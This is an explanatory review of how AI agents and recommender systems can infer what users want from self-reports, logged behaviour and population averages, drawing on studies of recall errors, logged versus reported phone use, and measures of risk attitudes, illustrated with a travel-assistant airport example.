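# Self-report, observed behaviour and population averages as evidence of what users want

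## What does it mean to infer what a user wants, and from what evidence?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from incomplete evidence: what they say, what they have done, or what other people usually choose. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a person sees next, have long depended on it. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, now do too. A bad guess does more harm when an agent makes it, because the agent acts on the guess and some actions are hard to undo.

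An agent has to infer what a user wants because people leave much of it out of their requests. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may well buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller didn't rule out such a layover, probably because the objection seemed too obvious to mention.

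Agents that operate a phone competently still often fail to work out what its user wants. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 130 deliberately incomplete tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a log of 3,051 past events in the life of one fictional user. One task is to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log shows which restaurant the user means, but the agent has to ask a simulated user for the time and the number of guests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required operations, but it got everything right on only 47.7% of tasks. Part of that gap arises because a task has about five criteria on average and missing one fails the whole task. The rest reflects a real weakness in finding out what the user wants. The model got 76% of the details right where the log held the answer and 51% where only the user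 did, and it asked for fewer than half of the latter. If anything, the test was easier than real use, because wherever the log gave mixed evidence of a habit, the experts who prepared the tasks revised the log until the habit was clear.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of personalised agents, describes how an agent infers a user's preferences and acts on them. The agent collects data $D_u$ about a user $u$ and computes from them an estimate of the user's preferences, $\hat{p}_u = p(D_u)$. It then picks each action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, \hat{p}_u)$, where $s_t$ is the situation outside the agent and $h_t$ is what the agent holds in memory. The agent adds the user's reaction to $D_u$ and repeats the process. Because it acts on an estimate and never has access to the preferences themselves, an error in the data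 carries through to the action.

An agent without an estimate of what its user wants still isn't neutral. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and 100 people decisions about drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Most of the models showed the same degree of caution each time they perceived the same risk, and five of the six kept roughly the same order, from cautious to bold, across all three tasks. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's. The models were deciding for themselves and not for a user, but it seems fair to infer that an assistant that knows nothing about its user's attitude to risk may fall back on its own.

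### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

"What the user wants" can mean at least three things. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, whether or not they were asked. A *revealed preference* is the preference that best explains what the person chose. A *considered preference* is what the person would want after informed reflection.

A man signing up for a video app ticks "documentaries", but most nights he watches cat videos until one in the morning. If he compared a month of his viewing history with a month of his sleep, he would want twenty minutes of cat videos and then bed. His stated preference is for documentaries, his revealed preference is for cat videos late into the night, and his considered preference is for a few cat videos and no documentaries. Recommendations based on the sign-up form would bore him, while those based on his viewing history would keep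 him up. To serve his considered preference, the app would have to infer something he has neither said nor shown in his behaviour.

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) depicts a fictional boardroom argument about a similar case, involving poetry instead of sleep. It also mentions a starker case, in which a model that assumes people choose rationally may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke.

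In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel explains why it isn't safe to aim only at what people ask for, only at what their behaviour suggests they want, or only at what they would want if they were rational and informed. People who get exactly what they asked for may find, like King Midas, that they asked for the wrong thing. Behaviour is ambiguous because many different goals can explain the same act. Somebody who reaches the airport an hour before departure may hate waiting, may not much mind missing a flight, or may know that this airport is quick. Behaviour also covers only the situations a person has met, which leaves out most emergencies. Gabriel calls the third target "informed preferences", the nearest equivalent of considered preference, and nobody can infer these from data without first deciding how to correct the data. Which of the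 three should count is disputed, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats it as unclear which has authority.

Developers already ask their systems to look past the literal request. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, and implicit standards that the user might not mention even if asked. It accepts reliance on the model that the user "would endorse on reflection". It also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

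### Asking, watching and starting from the average

An assistant can ask users what they want. The answer may be a stated preference ("I like to be early") or a *retrospective self-report*, a person's account from memory of what they did or how they felt ("I was early last time"). An assistant can easily confuse the two because they sound alike.

An assistant can also use *direct observation*, which means recording behaviour as it happens, for example in clicks, purchases, edits or app logs. Recommender systems mostly observe *engagement*, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. To infer a preference from such a record, the assistant needs to know the *choice set*, the options the person knew about and could have taken when choosing. Records seldom contain it. This is the problem of the *missing counterfactual*, in which the record omits the options not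 taken, or what the person would have done if offered them. An assistant that ignores this gap risks *overinterpretation*, reading a preference into behaviour that has another cause or no particular meaning. For example, running to the gate because a bus broke down is not evidence that a passenger likes running.

A *population benchmark* is the average or usual choice in a population or group, used as a default for an individual. It is the only one of the three sources that an assistant can use before the user has said or done anything, but it contains no information about how this user differs from everybody else.

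Two terms from measurement theory help in judging all of these. A method has *validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure, and *reliability* if it gives the same result when repeated. A method can have one without the other. Suppose an assistant asks a woman on three occasions how early she gets to the airport, and each time she answers "two hours". Her answer is reliable, but if she is repeating the airline's advice and actually turns up much later, it is not a valid measure of what she does.

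Errors come in two kinds as well. *Random error* varies from one measurement to the next and averages out with more data. If single measurements scatter with a standard deviation $\sigma$ (roughly, their typical distance from the mean), then the mean of $n$ independent measurements has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the data halves the error. *Systematic error* shifts all measurements in the same direction and does not shrink with more data. Suppose a phone registers an arrival only when it joins the terminal's wireless network, ten minutes after its owner walks in. Every figure is then ten minutes too low, and so is the average of a thousand trips.

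Large companies have so much data that systematic error is their main concern. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Smitha Milli and colleagues examine whether engagement, such as clicks and shares, is a valid measure of what users value. They treat value as a hidden quantity that each kind of engagement indicates imperfectly, and they estimate the links between them. To do this, they need one signal they can trust, for which they already know the probability that a user values an item given the signal. They ran the method on Twitter with millions of users. At that scale random error is very small, and the accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on whether that one signal is trustworthy.

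### The 2024 report on risk

The most direct comparison of the three sources is in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report on the narrower question of how much risk an AI agent should take on behalf of its user. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published it in September 2024 with funding from OpenAI.

In their opening example, Nate and Kate both like restaurant A, a fashionable place that takes no reservations, more than twice as much as restaurant B, a mediocre one that does. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A. Suppose each of them values dinner at A at 10, dinner at B at 4 and no dinner at 0. The expected utility of trying A, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with a certain 4 at B. Nate tries A, but Kate books B because she would rather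 be sure of a decent meal. They agree on the values and the odds but want different things from an assistant, so it also needs to know their attitudes to risk.

One way to respond is to build the agent as a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk. The alternative is to treat it as an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool, partly because a good copy needs good data. They want a record of a user's behaviour to meet three requirements:

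- It should cover varied circumstances.
- It should include the options the user decided against.
- It should not be a biased sample, for instance one that contains only the decisions that turned out well.

They then go through the three sources of such data. In outline, their comparison runs as follows.

| Source | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Direct and easy to collect; covers general tendencies as well as past acts | Memory loses and distorts things, especially when the question is about the past |
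| Direct observation | Detailed and close to what the person really does, with some of the setting included | Needs thorough digital records; may lack the rejected options and any sign of whether the person was satisfied; invites overinterpretation |
| Population benchmark | A broad default to start from and adjust | Flattens the differences between people; raises ethical objections where group traits stand in for evidence about the individual |

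The comparison is a useful map, but it has no numbers in it. An assistant that holds two conflicting figures can't tell from it which error is likely to be larger. It also credits direct observation with high validity on the ground that the recorded acts are of the same kind as the acts the agent will perform. That is a good reason to trust the record as a measure of what the user does. Whether it measures what the user wants is a further question, as the man with the cat videos shows. (On risk in particular, the report comes out in favour of asking people about their general willingness to take risks, and of starting each user from one of a few ready-made profiles.)

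Ellis and Huang compared past choices with written instructions as evidence of what people want. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's past choices, another received the instructions, and each predicted the same person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%, while random guessing would get 50%. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. Choices worked better for about half the people, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the remaining quarter. The setting favoured choices in a way that everyday life does not, because both lotteries were on the screen each time, so the record showed exactly what each person had turned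 down.

### How early should the assistant get her to the airport?

Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that asks its users how early they usually get to the airport. With the addition of the invented figures below, the example can illustrate self-report, observed behaviour and population averages.

A traveller asks her assistant to book a car to the airport. When asked about her habits, she says she arrives "about two hours" before a flight. Her phone recorded her arriving 120, 50, 95, 60 and 105 minutes before departure on her last five trips, a mean of 86 minutes with a standard deviation of about 30. The average across all travellers is 120 minutes, and the standard deviation between people is also 30.

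Her own figure agrees with the population's, but the two may not be independent evidence against the third source. She may have picked up "two hours" from the advice that everybody hears, in which case her answer adds little to the average. Her answer is also a retrospective self-report, so she has told the assistant what she thinks she does, but not yet what she would like.

The phone's record doesn't depend on her memory, but it covers only five trips. By the formula above, the typical error of the mean is 30/√5, or about 13 minutes. The gap between 86 and 120 is two and a half times that, so chance alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation. An average of 86 wouldn't be very unusual, either: if arrival times follow a bell curve, about one traveller in eight has an even lower average. Five trips also can't cover many kinds of airport, times of day or seasons. The phone doesn't record whether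 she could have caught an earlier train, or whether she planned the 50-minute arrival or got stuck in traffic. If it logs only the flights she boarded, it omits any she missed, and those trips would be the best evidence of whether she leaves too little time.

The assistant still has to tell the driver a time. It could plan for 120 minutes, 86 minutes, or something in between. The traveller may never have thought about it, and on reflection might want none of these.

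## How accurately do people report what they did?

The traveller says she gets to the airport about two hours before a flight, but her phone recorded an average of 86 minutes. She may still have answered honestly and carefully. Answering a question about past behaviour involves several mental tasks, and each can go wrong in a different way.

### From the question to the answer

In *Why Researchers Should Think "Real-Time"*, a handbook chapter on measuring daily life, Schwarz (2011) divides answering a self-report question into five steps. People interpret the question, recall what they can, form an answer, fit it to the options offered, and sometimes edit it before giving it.

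The first source of error is misunderstanding the question, which can happen even when every word is familiar. "How early do you get to the airport?" doesn't specify whether to count arrival at the kerb or at the gate, or whether to include family holidays. People resolve such ambiguities using whatever cues they have, including ones the questioner didn't intend. If a survey asks how often they felt "really irritated" yesterday, they assume it means small annoyances and report those, but if it asks about the last six months, they report serious ones. They also avoid telling the same questioner the same thing twice. In one experiment, people's ratings of their happiness and their satisfaction with life correlated at 0.95 when the two questions seemed to come from different researchers, and at 0.75 when they came from the same one. An assistant that rephrases a question to check an earlier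 answer may therefore get a different answer simply because it asked again.

At the retrieval step, the main error is that people lose track of individual occasions. Most people know at once how many times they have divorced, and they can work out how often they have moved to another city by going through their schools and jobs. But when people do something often, similar occasions blend into a general picture with no date or place attached. Someone who often sees a doctor can describe a typical visit in detail but can't pick out the one in early March. A woman who flies every month probably remembers her routine and perhaps the day she ran to the gate. This is a problem for an assistant, because it most needs to learn what its user does repeatedly, and those occasions are the hardest to recall individually.

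People who can't count occasions have to estimate, and their errors depend on how they do it. Some multiply a rate. A man who usually goes to church on Sundays will say four times a month, forgetting the Sundays he missed. The traveller's "two hours" may be a similar estimate, based on the plan and leaving out the bad days. Others extrapolate from one day. Someone who took three painkillers today, but knows today was bad, might assume two a day and report fourteen a week. People asked about the distant past tend to give an answer close to the present, because they start from what they do now and adjust too little. But when they expect a change, they "remember" one, so patients who assume that a treatment works tend to recall their earlier condition as worse than it was.

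People also take hints from the answer options. They assume that the middle of a scale is what most people do, and they give higher figures when the scale offers higher figures. The effect is stronger when they remember less, and it makes people look more alike than they are. So if an assistant offers "one hour, two hours or three hours", it is partly supplying the answer, and what looks like evidence about one person can partly reflect a population average.

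The order of the options in a list also affects which one people choose. They tend to choose early options from a list they read and late ones from a list they hear, so a voice assistant and a text assistant could get different answers from the same user. *Social desirability*, the wish to give an answer that looks good, affects the last step, editing. Schwarz describes its influence as typically modest, limited to questions that people find threatening, and greater face to face than in a questionnaire they fill in alone.

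### Options that people turned down

Asking people about options they rejected is even less promising, because they remember those options less well than the ones they chose. In two laboratory experiments reported in *Adaptive Memory*, people chose between words and later had to recall them. Average recall scores were 22.6 for chosen words and 14.6 for unchosen ones in the first experiment, and 18.5 and 11.3 in the second. Choosing words is very different from choosing travel plans, but the gap is probably at least as large in daily life, because people live with the option they chose and usually never encounter the other one again.

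People's memories may shift in favour of what they chose. For example, a buyer who picks a house with a hole in the roof over one with a wonderful view may later remember the view as belonging to the house they bought. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed experiments on such errors. They found solid evidence that people credit good features to the wrong option when they have to recognise which option a feature came from, but much weaker evidence that people selectively forget the faults of what they chose. The act of choosing seems to matter, because people who were given an option did not show the bias unless they believed that somebody had picked it in their best interest.

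People sometimes remember the options they rejected. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, Biderman and Shohamy (2021) report five experiments with 612 people, which found that deliberating between two options can link them in memory. The better the chosen option turned out, the less people valued the one they had rejected. A traveller who deliberated between two flights may therefore remember both. She is less likely to have deliberated over when to leave the house, and she can't recall rejecting an earlier train if she never considered it. Logs usually omit rejected options too, so an assistant can't count on her memory to supply what they leave out.

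### Reported and logged use

Smartphones have made it possible to check what people say they did against a record of what they did. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled the studies that had done so, following a preregistered analysis plan. Their main analysis combined 66 correlations from 44 studies, with a total sample of about 52,000. Each was a correlation between people's reported and logged use of a phone, a social network or another digital medium.

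The pooled correlation between reported and logged use was weak, at 0.38, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation. Squaring it gives 0.14, so differences in reported use accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use. If both measures follow a joint bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one who reports more use is the heavier user about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

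Parry and colleagues also compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. The reported average was within 5% of the logged average in only three cases, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Overall, reported use was 1.21 times logged use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so it is unclear whether people generally report too much or too little. Results also varied widely between studies, and neither the kind of participant nor the logging method explained the variation. An assistant therefore can't correct a self-report by multiplying it by a standard factor.

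In one small study in the collection, 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes when the logged average was 4, yet the correlation between reported and logged time was 0.87. They greatly overreported the amount, but their answers put heavy and light users in nearly the right order.

Media use is unusually hard to report accurately because people pick up a phone for seconds at a time, often while doing something else. A trip to the airport is rarer and has a clear beginning and end, so travellers may well report it more accurately than the 0.38 figure suggests. No comparable body of research covers airport arrivals.

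Describing frequency in words is no more reliable than estimating it in numbers. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 people, mostly young women and many of them with an eating disorder, how often they had used TikTok in the past month, on a scale from "never" to "constantly". They also obtained each person's data file from TikTok. The answers put people in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for the number of videos TikTok had shown them and 0.65 for the number of sessions. But TikTok had shown 99 videos to one person who answered "sometimes" and 19,526 to another who gave the same answer. If a user tells an assistant that she "sometimes" leaves herself barely enough time, the assistant learns very little about how often she does it.

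Research on AI use points the same way. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis by Voncken (2025), compared survey answers with ChatGPT histories that users had donated. The survey gave a workable idea of how much people used the chatbot, but it could easily miss short, one-line or technical exchanges. Voncken compared groups and didn't link individuals' answers to their logs, so the thesis can't show whether individuals reported their own use correctly.

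### Why an average can be right when individuals are wrong

A group's reports can be accurate on average even when most of its members are far off. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed data from American teenagers whose phones logged their app use for three weeks. The 376 who also reported their total screen time for those weeks gave an average of 4.73 hours a day, while the logs showed 4.89. The difference of about ten minutes could easily be due to chance.

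The correlation between the two measures, however, was only 0.45. With the standard deviations, 2.87 hours for the logs and 3.81 for the reports, this is enough to work out how far a single teenager's report typically lay from the log:

$$\sigma_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2.87^2 + 3.81^2 - 2 \times 0.45 \times 2.87 \times 3.81} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}$$

The average of the reports was off by ten minutes, while the typical individual report was off by more than three and a half hours. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Dividing 3.6 hours by the square root of 376 gives an expected error of about 11 minutes in the average, close to what Zhao and colleagues found. A telephone company could confidently use such reports to plan its network, but an assistant has only one user, so other people's errors can't cancel out hers.

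Social media use shows the same pattern. The teenagers reported an average of 1.44 hours on a typical day over the past year, while their logs showed an average of 1.64. The difference was fairly small, but 22% of them overreported their use by at least half an hour and 31% underreported it by at least that much.

The teenagers' reports also agreed better with the logs when the reports covered a recent period. For total screen time, the correlation was 0.45 for the past three weeks and 0.18 for the past year. Memory probably explains only part of this difference, because the phones had logged only three weeks, and a teenager whose habits had changed could describe the year accurately and still disagree with the log. Even so, an assistant has good reason to ask about a user's last trip before asking about the past year.

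### Remembered enjoyment

An assistant may also need evidence of whether its user enjoyed something. A phone can't log enjoyment, so researchers compare what people say afterwards with what they said at the time.

The best-known finding is the *peak-end effect*, in which people looking back on an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end. In a study of colonoscopies that Schwarz describes, patients' later ratings of the pain depended mainly on the worst moment and the last one, and hardly at all on the procedure's length. Adding a few moments of milder discomfort at the end improved the ratings and made patients more likely to return for another colonoscopy, even though it increased the total discomfort.

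*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results and found a strong correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later judgements. The length of the experience had almost no effect on those judgements. But the average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak and end did. A remembered rating may therefore be a fair guide to how pleasant an experience was overall, not just at its peak and end, but it is little help in judging how long the unpleasant part lasted, which matters for a travel assistant.

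The effect also appears outside hospitals and laboratories. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets in which 1,889 people had repeatedly reported their well-being in daily life. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on how these people later judged the whole period. The size of that influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, so careful wording may reduce the problem.

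Ratings also change with delay, because people draw on different information. During an experience, they can report the feeling directly. A day later, they have to reconstruct it from memories of particular moments, which they can do fairly well, especially if a questionnaire takes them through the day one episode at a time. When asked much later, or asked how they "usually" feel, they rely on general beliefs about that kind of activity.

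Schwarz gives two examples. In the first, Americans in a national survey rated activities with their children highest of 28 activities. But when 909 employed women in Texas went through the previous day episode by episode, looking after their children ranked just above working, housework and commuting. (The women may have found it easier to admit that the children were a pain last night than that they don't enjoy them.) In the second, students followed before, during and after a spring-break holiday expected and remembered stronger feelings, both good and bad, than they reported during it. Their memories were nonetheless a better predictor than their feelings at the time of whether they wanted to repeat the holiday.

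Consistency between a user's predictions, choices and memories can therefore mislead. A user may predict that she'll love a long beach holiday, book it, remember loving it and ask for another, all because of the same belief about beach holidays. An assistant that only has to predict her next booking should use what she remembers. If it is trying to give her a holiday she enjoys while she is on it, it would do better to ask her during the holiday how she is finding it.

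### Do people hide what they did?

People may misreport what they did because they misremember it or because they are reluctant to admit it. Researchers can partly separate these two causes with a *list experiment*, which lets people disclose an embarrassing fact without anyone learning who disclosed it.

They split people at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many of them are true, without saying which. The other sees the same three plus a sensitive one and does the same. Because chance alone decided who went where, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. Any difference between the averages is therefore an estimate of the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true:

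$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y}_{\text{four statements}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{three statements}}$$

If the averages are 1.34 and 1.20, for instance, the estimate is 14%. A person who says all four statements are true reveals the secret, so researchers mix common statements with rare ones to make that unlikely.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used the method on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its workers have a reason to hide their use of AI, since some studies forbid it. Of 2,500 workers, 504 answered a direct question about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. The other 1,996 each saw two lists, one of which included the sensitive statement, and this gave two estimates to average.

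When asked directly, 11.3% of respondents said they had used AI. The lists gave an estimate of 14.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is little sign of concealment, though the lists can't rule out a moderate amount. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, wider than the interval for the direct question despite the much larger sample. The harmless statements that keep people's answers secret also add noise, because answers to them vary.

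Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them by time to the studies these workers had taken part in. They found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT for at least one study. This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey results, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to hand over their records. But about 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If they had behaved like the weekly users in this group, about 43% of the survey sample would have used AI at least once, three times the estimate from the lists. Some of that gap may come from errors by the AI model that classified the chats, because a single misread exchange is enough to count a worker as having used AI.

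If much of the gap is real, secrecy is a poor explanation for it. A list experiment makes it easier for people to admit what they would otherwise hide, but it doesn't help those who have forgotten or who understood the question differently. Both problems seem likely here. AI help turned up in only 1% of studies, and these workers had completed more than 1,700 studies each on average. In 40% of the cases, the help involved a single exchange. Someone who pasted one question into ChatGPT two years ago may not remember it, or may not consider it help.

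### What the logs leave out

All these comparisons treat the log as the truth, but it is incomplete. The teenagers in Zhao and colleagues' study reported 2.48 hours of gaming a day, while their phones logged 0.52. The teenagers' figure was probably more accurate, since they said only a third of their gaming took place on phones. The close match in total screen time is therefore less impressive. If the reports included roughly two hours of gaming on consoles and computers, they must have left out about two hours of phone use, and the two errors happened to cancel out. Some of the typical gap of 3.6 hours then comes from what the log misses.

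Logs can also overstate use. Parry and colleagues warn that some tracking tools count an app running in the background as active use. Errors in the logs would have to be large to explain the low correlation of 0.38. If the errors in reports and logs are random and unrelated, then by a standard formula, noise in the logs multiplies the correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the logs that reflects real differences in use. For the correlation between reports and actual use to be 0.8, $\rho$ would have to be $(0.38/0.8)^2$, or about 0.23, so more than three quarters of the variation in the logs would be noise. That is hard to believe of phone logs in general, though a log of phone gaming might be that bad as a measure of all gaming.

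People who hand over their logs may also differ from those who don't. Griffiths and colleagues cite compliance rates of only 13% to 35% when researchers ask people to find and upload phone records. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, the 237 people who donated their chats tended to confide more in chatbots, were more often single and had lower well-being than those who declined. Refusal doesn't always distort a sample. When Sehgal and colleagues asked earlier ChatGPT donors for their Prolific records as well, those who agreed and those who refused had used ChatGPT almost equally often. An assistant that reads its own user's phone doesn't depend on volunteers, but it still misses what she does on her laptop or games console and any trip she takes with only her work phone.

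People's answers differ from the logs even when they are asked on the spot, which should avoid most memory problems. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* (Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues, 2022), 159 adolescents reported six times a day for three weeks how long they had just spent on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. They reported about 14 minutes per hour, while their phones logged 6. Reported and logged time had a correlation of 0.44 across adolescents and 0.30 across moments for the same adolescent.

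Verbeij and colleagues nevertheless argue that such reports are about as useful as logs for predicting other things. For example, both measures linked more social media use to feeling closer to friends, with effects of 0.094 and 0.096. The evidence is weaker for the other outcomes. Most of the effects were close to zero, so the two measures could easily agree, and where they weren't, the choice of measure could change the conclusion. Social media use had a positive effect on the well-being of half the adolescents when it was measured with logs, but of only 15% when it was measured with their own reports.

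People may report their behaviour more accurately when they don't have to estimate minutes. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study by Irmer and Schmiedek in which people gave a daily rating, from 1 to 5, of how intensely they had used an app. For Instagram and TikTok, each person's ratings closely tracked their logged screen time from day to day, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The correlations between people were much weaker, at 0.36 and 0.58, presumably because people interpret the scale differently. This is a single study, but it suggests that it would be better to ask the traveller at the gate whether she left less time than usual today. She can probably answer that even if she doesn't know how many minutes early she usually is.

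## Can people say what they want in general, or what they would choose?

An assistant can ask its user what she is like ("Are you a cautious traveller?"), what she would choose ("Would you get up an hour earlier to be surer of catching the flight?") or why she chose something ("Why did you leave so late on Tuesday?"). These questions don't require her to count or date past occasions, so memory errors matter less. But she may be wrong about what she is like, misjudge what she would do when it mattered, or give a reason that didn't influence her choice.

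Risk-taking is a good test case because psychologists and economists have measured it with self-ratings, imaginary gambles, gambles for real money and counts of risky habits. A travel assistant also needs to know how willing a user is to take risks, since leaving later for the airport means less waiting but a greater chance of missing the flight.

### Rating oneself

In 2004, a German household survey asked 22,019 people whether they were generally prepared to take risks or tried to avoid them, on a scale from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). The most common answer was 5, and about 7% of people chose 0 (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, *Individual Risk Attitudes*, 2009).

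The question is vague, and people who feel the same about danger could answer it differently because they see different dangers in the world. Dohmen and colleagues therefore put it to another 450 Germans, who also made a series of choices between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure sum that rose from nothing to €190 in steps of €10. One in seven was actually paid. Those who rated themselves as more willing to take risks required a larger sure sum to give up the gamble. They were probably not just trying to be consistent, because more than 20 minutes and 85 other questions separated the rating from the gamble.

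In the main survey, the general rating predicted all four of the risky behaviours that Dohmen and colleagues examined: owning shares, playing sport, being self-employed and smoking. Questions about particular areas of life predicted behaviour in those areas better than the general rating did. People who were one standard deviation more willing to take risks in their careers were 43% more likely to be self-employed, and those who were one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 34% more likely to own shares. Participants reported these behaviours themselves, but few are likely to be wrong about whether they smoke.

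Ratings for different areas, such as driving, money and health, typically correlated at about 0.5. This means that if one person is bolder than another with money, they are also the bolder driver about two times in three. A general rating is therefore informative, but an assistant that books travel would do better to ask about travel.

### Imagining a choice

A question about a specific choice leaves less room for interpretation. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mostly students, a *price list* of ten pairs of lotteries. The safe lottery in each pair paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first row and rose by ten percentage points with each row. These are the fourth and fifth:

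| Row | Safe lottery | Risky lottery | Average payout, safe minus risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% chance of $2.00, 60% of $1.60 | 40% chance of $3.85, 60% of $0.10 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% chance of $2.00, 50% of $1.60 | 50% chance of $3.85, 50% of $0.10 | −$0.18 |

Somebody who cares only about the average payout plays safe in the first four rows and switches in the fifth. More cautious people switch later, so the number of safe choices is a measure of caution. Economists can convert it into a coefficient of risk aversion, $r$, by assuming that $x$ dollars have a utility of

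$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

A person who cares only about the average has an $r$ of 0. If $r$ is 0.5, utility grows with the square root of the money, and the person doesn't switch until the seventh row.

With these small prizes, people made 5.2 safe choices on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90. When they paid the money out, the averages rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2, but when the large prizes were imaginary, the averages stayed between 4.9 and 5.3.

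In this design, people always played for large real prizes after making the other choices, so the earlier rounds could have influenced them. In a follow-up published in 2005 under the same main title, Holt and Laury gave each of 168 students only one list. With small prizes, the students made an average of 5.7 safe choices for real money and 5.6 for imaginary money. With prizes 20 times as large, they made 6.7 for real money and 5.7 for imaginary money. Each row adds ten percentage points to the chance of the higher prize, so students who could really win $77 wanted a chance roughly ten points higher before they would gamble than students who only imagined it.

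Real payment doesn't always change people's answers. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard risk tasks, with and without payment, and found no significant differences, which agrees with Holt and Laury's result for small prizes. Hypothetical questions may therefore be good enough for everyday decisions but make people look bolder than they are when a lot is at stake. A traveller might tell her assistant that she would accept a one-in-fifty chance of missing a flight, but she may be less willing to take that risk when the flight is to her sister's wedding.

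### Are behavioural tasks better than questionnaires?

Many economists distrust questionnaires because there is no penalty for a careless or flattering answer. They prefer tasks in which people's choices determine what they earn. Such tasks also give everybody the same options and odds, which daily life does not. These advantages don't make behavioural tasks better evidence in every case.

The largest comparison is *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. It estimated how reliable each kind of measure was (how much of the difference between people was not random error) and how well measures of the same kind agreed.

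| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Willingness to take risks in general | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Alcoholic drinks in the past seven days | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Share of risky choices in a set of lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Behavioural tasks were by far the least reliable measures, even though most of them had many trials and most self-ratings had only one question. The reliability of frequency reports varied widely by topic, from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking.

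Different kinds of measures hardly agreed, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less. Random error explains only part of this. If we correct for it as we did with the phone logs, but in both measures, a correlation of 0.1 between self-ratings and behavioural tasks rises to $0.1/\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.26, which is still weak. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Self-ratings and behavioural tasks seem to measure largely different things.

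The tasks may partly measure things that have little to do with attitudes to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task can override people's usual tendencies, and that skill with numbers may affect their choices. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found support for the second idea, as the relation between people's cognitive abilities and their apparent willingness to take risks varied widely between behavioural tasks, depending on how each task presented the choices. When people rate their own willingness to take risks, by contrast, they can draw on years of experience.

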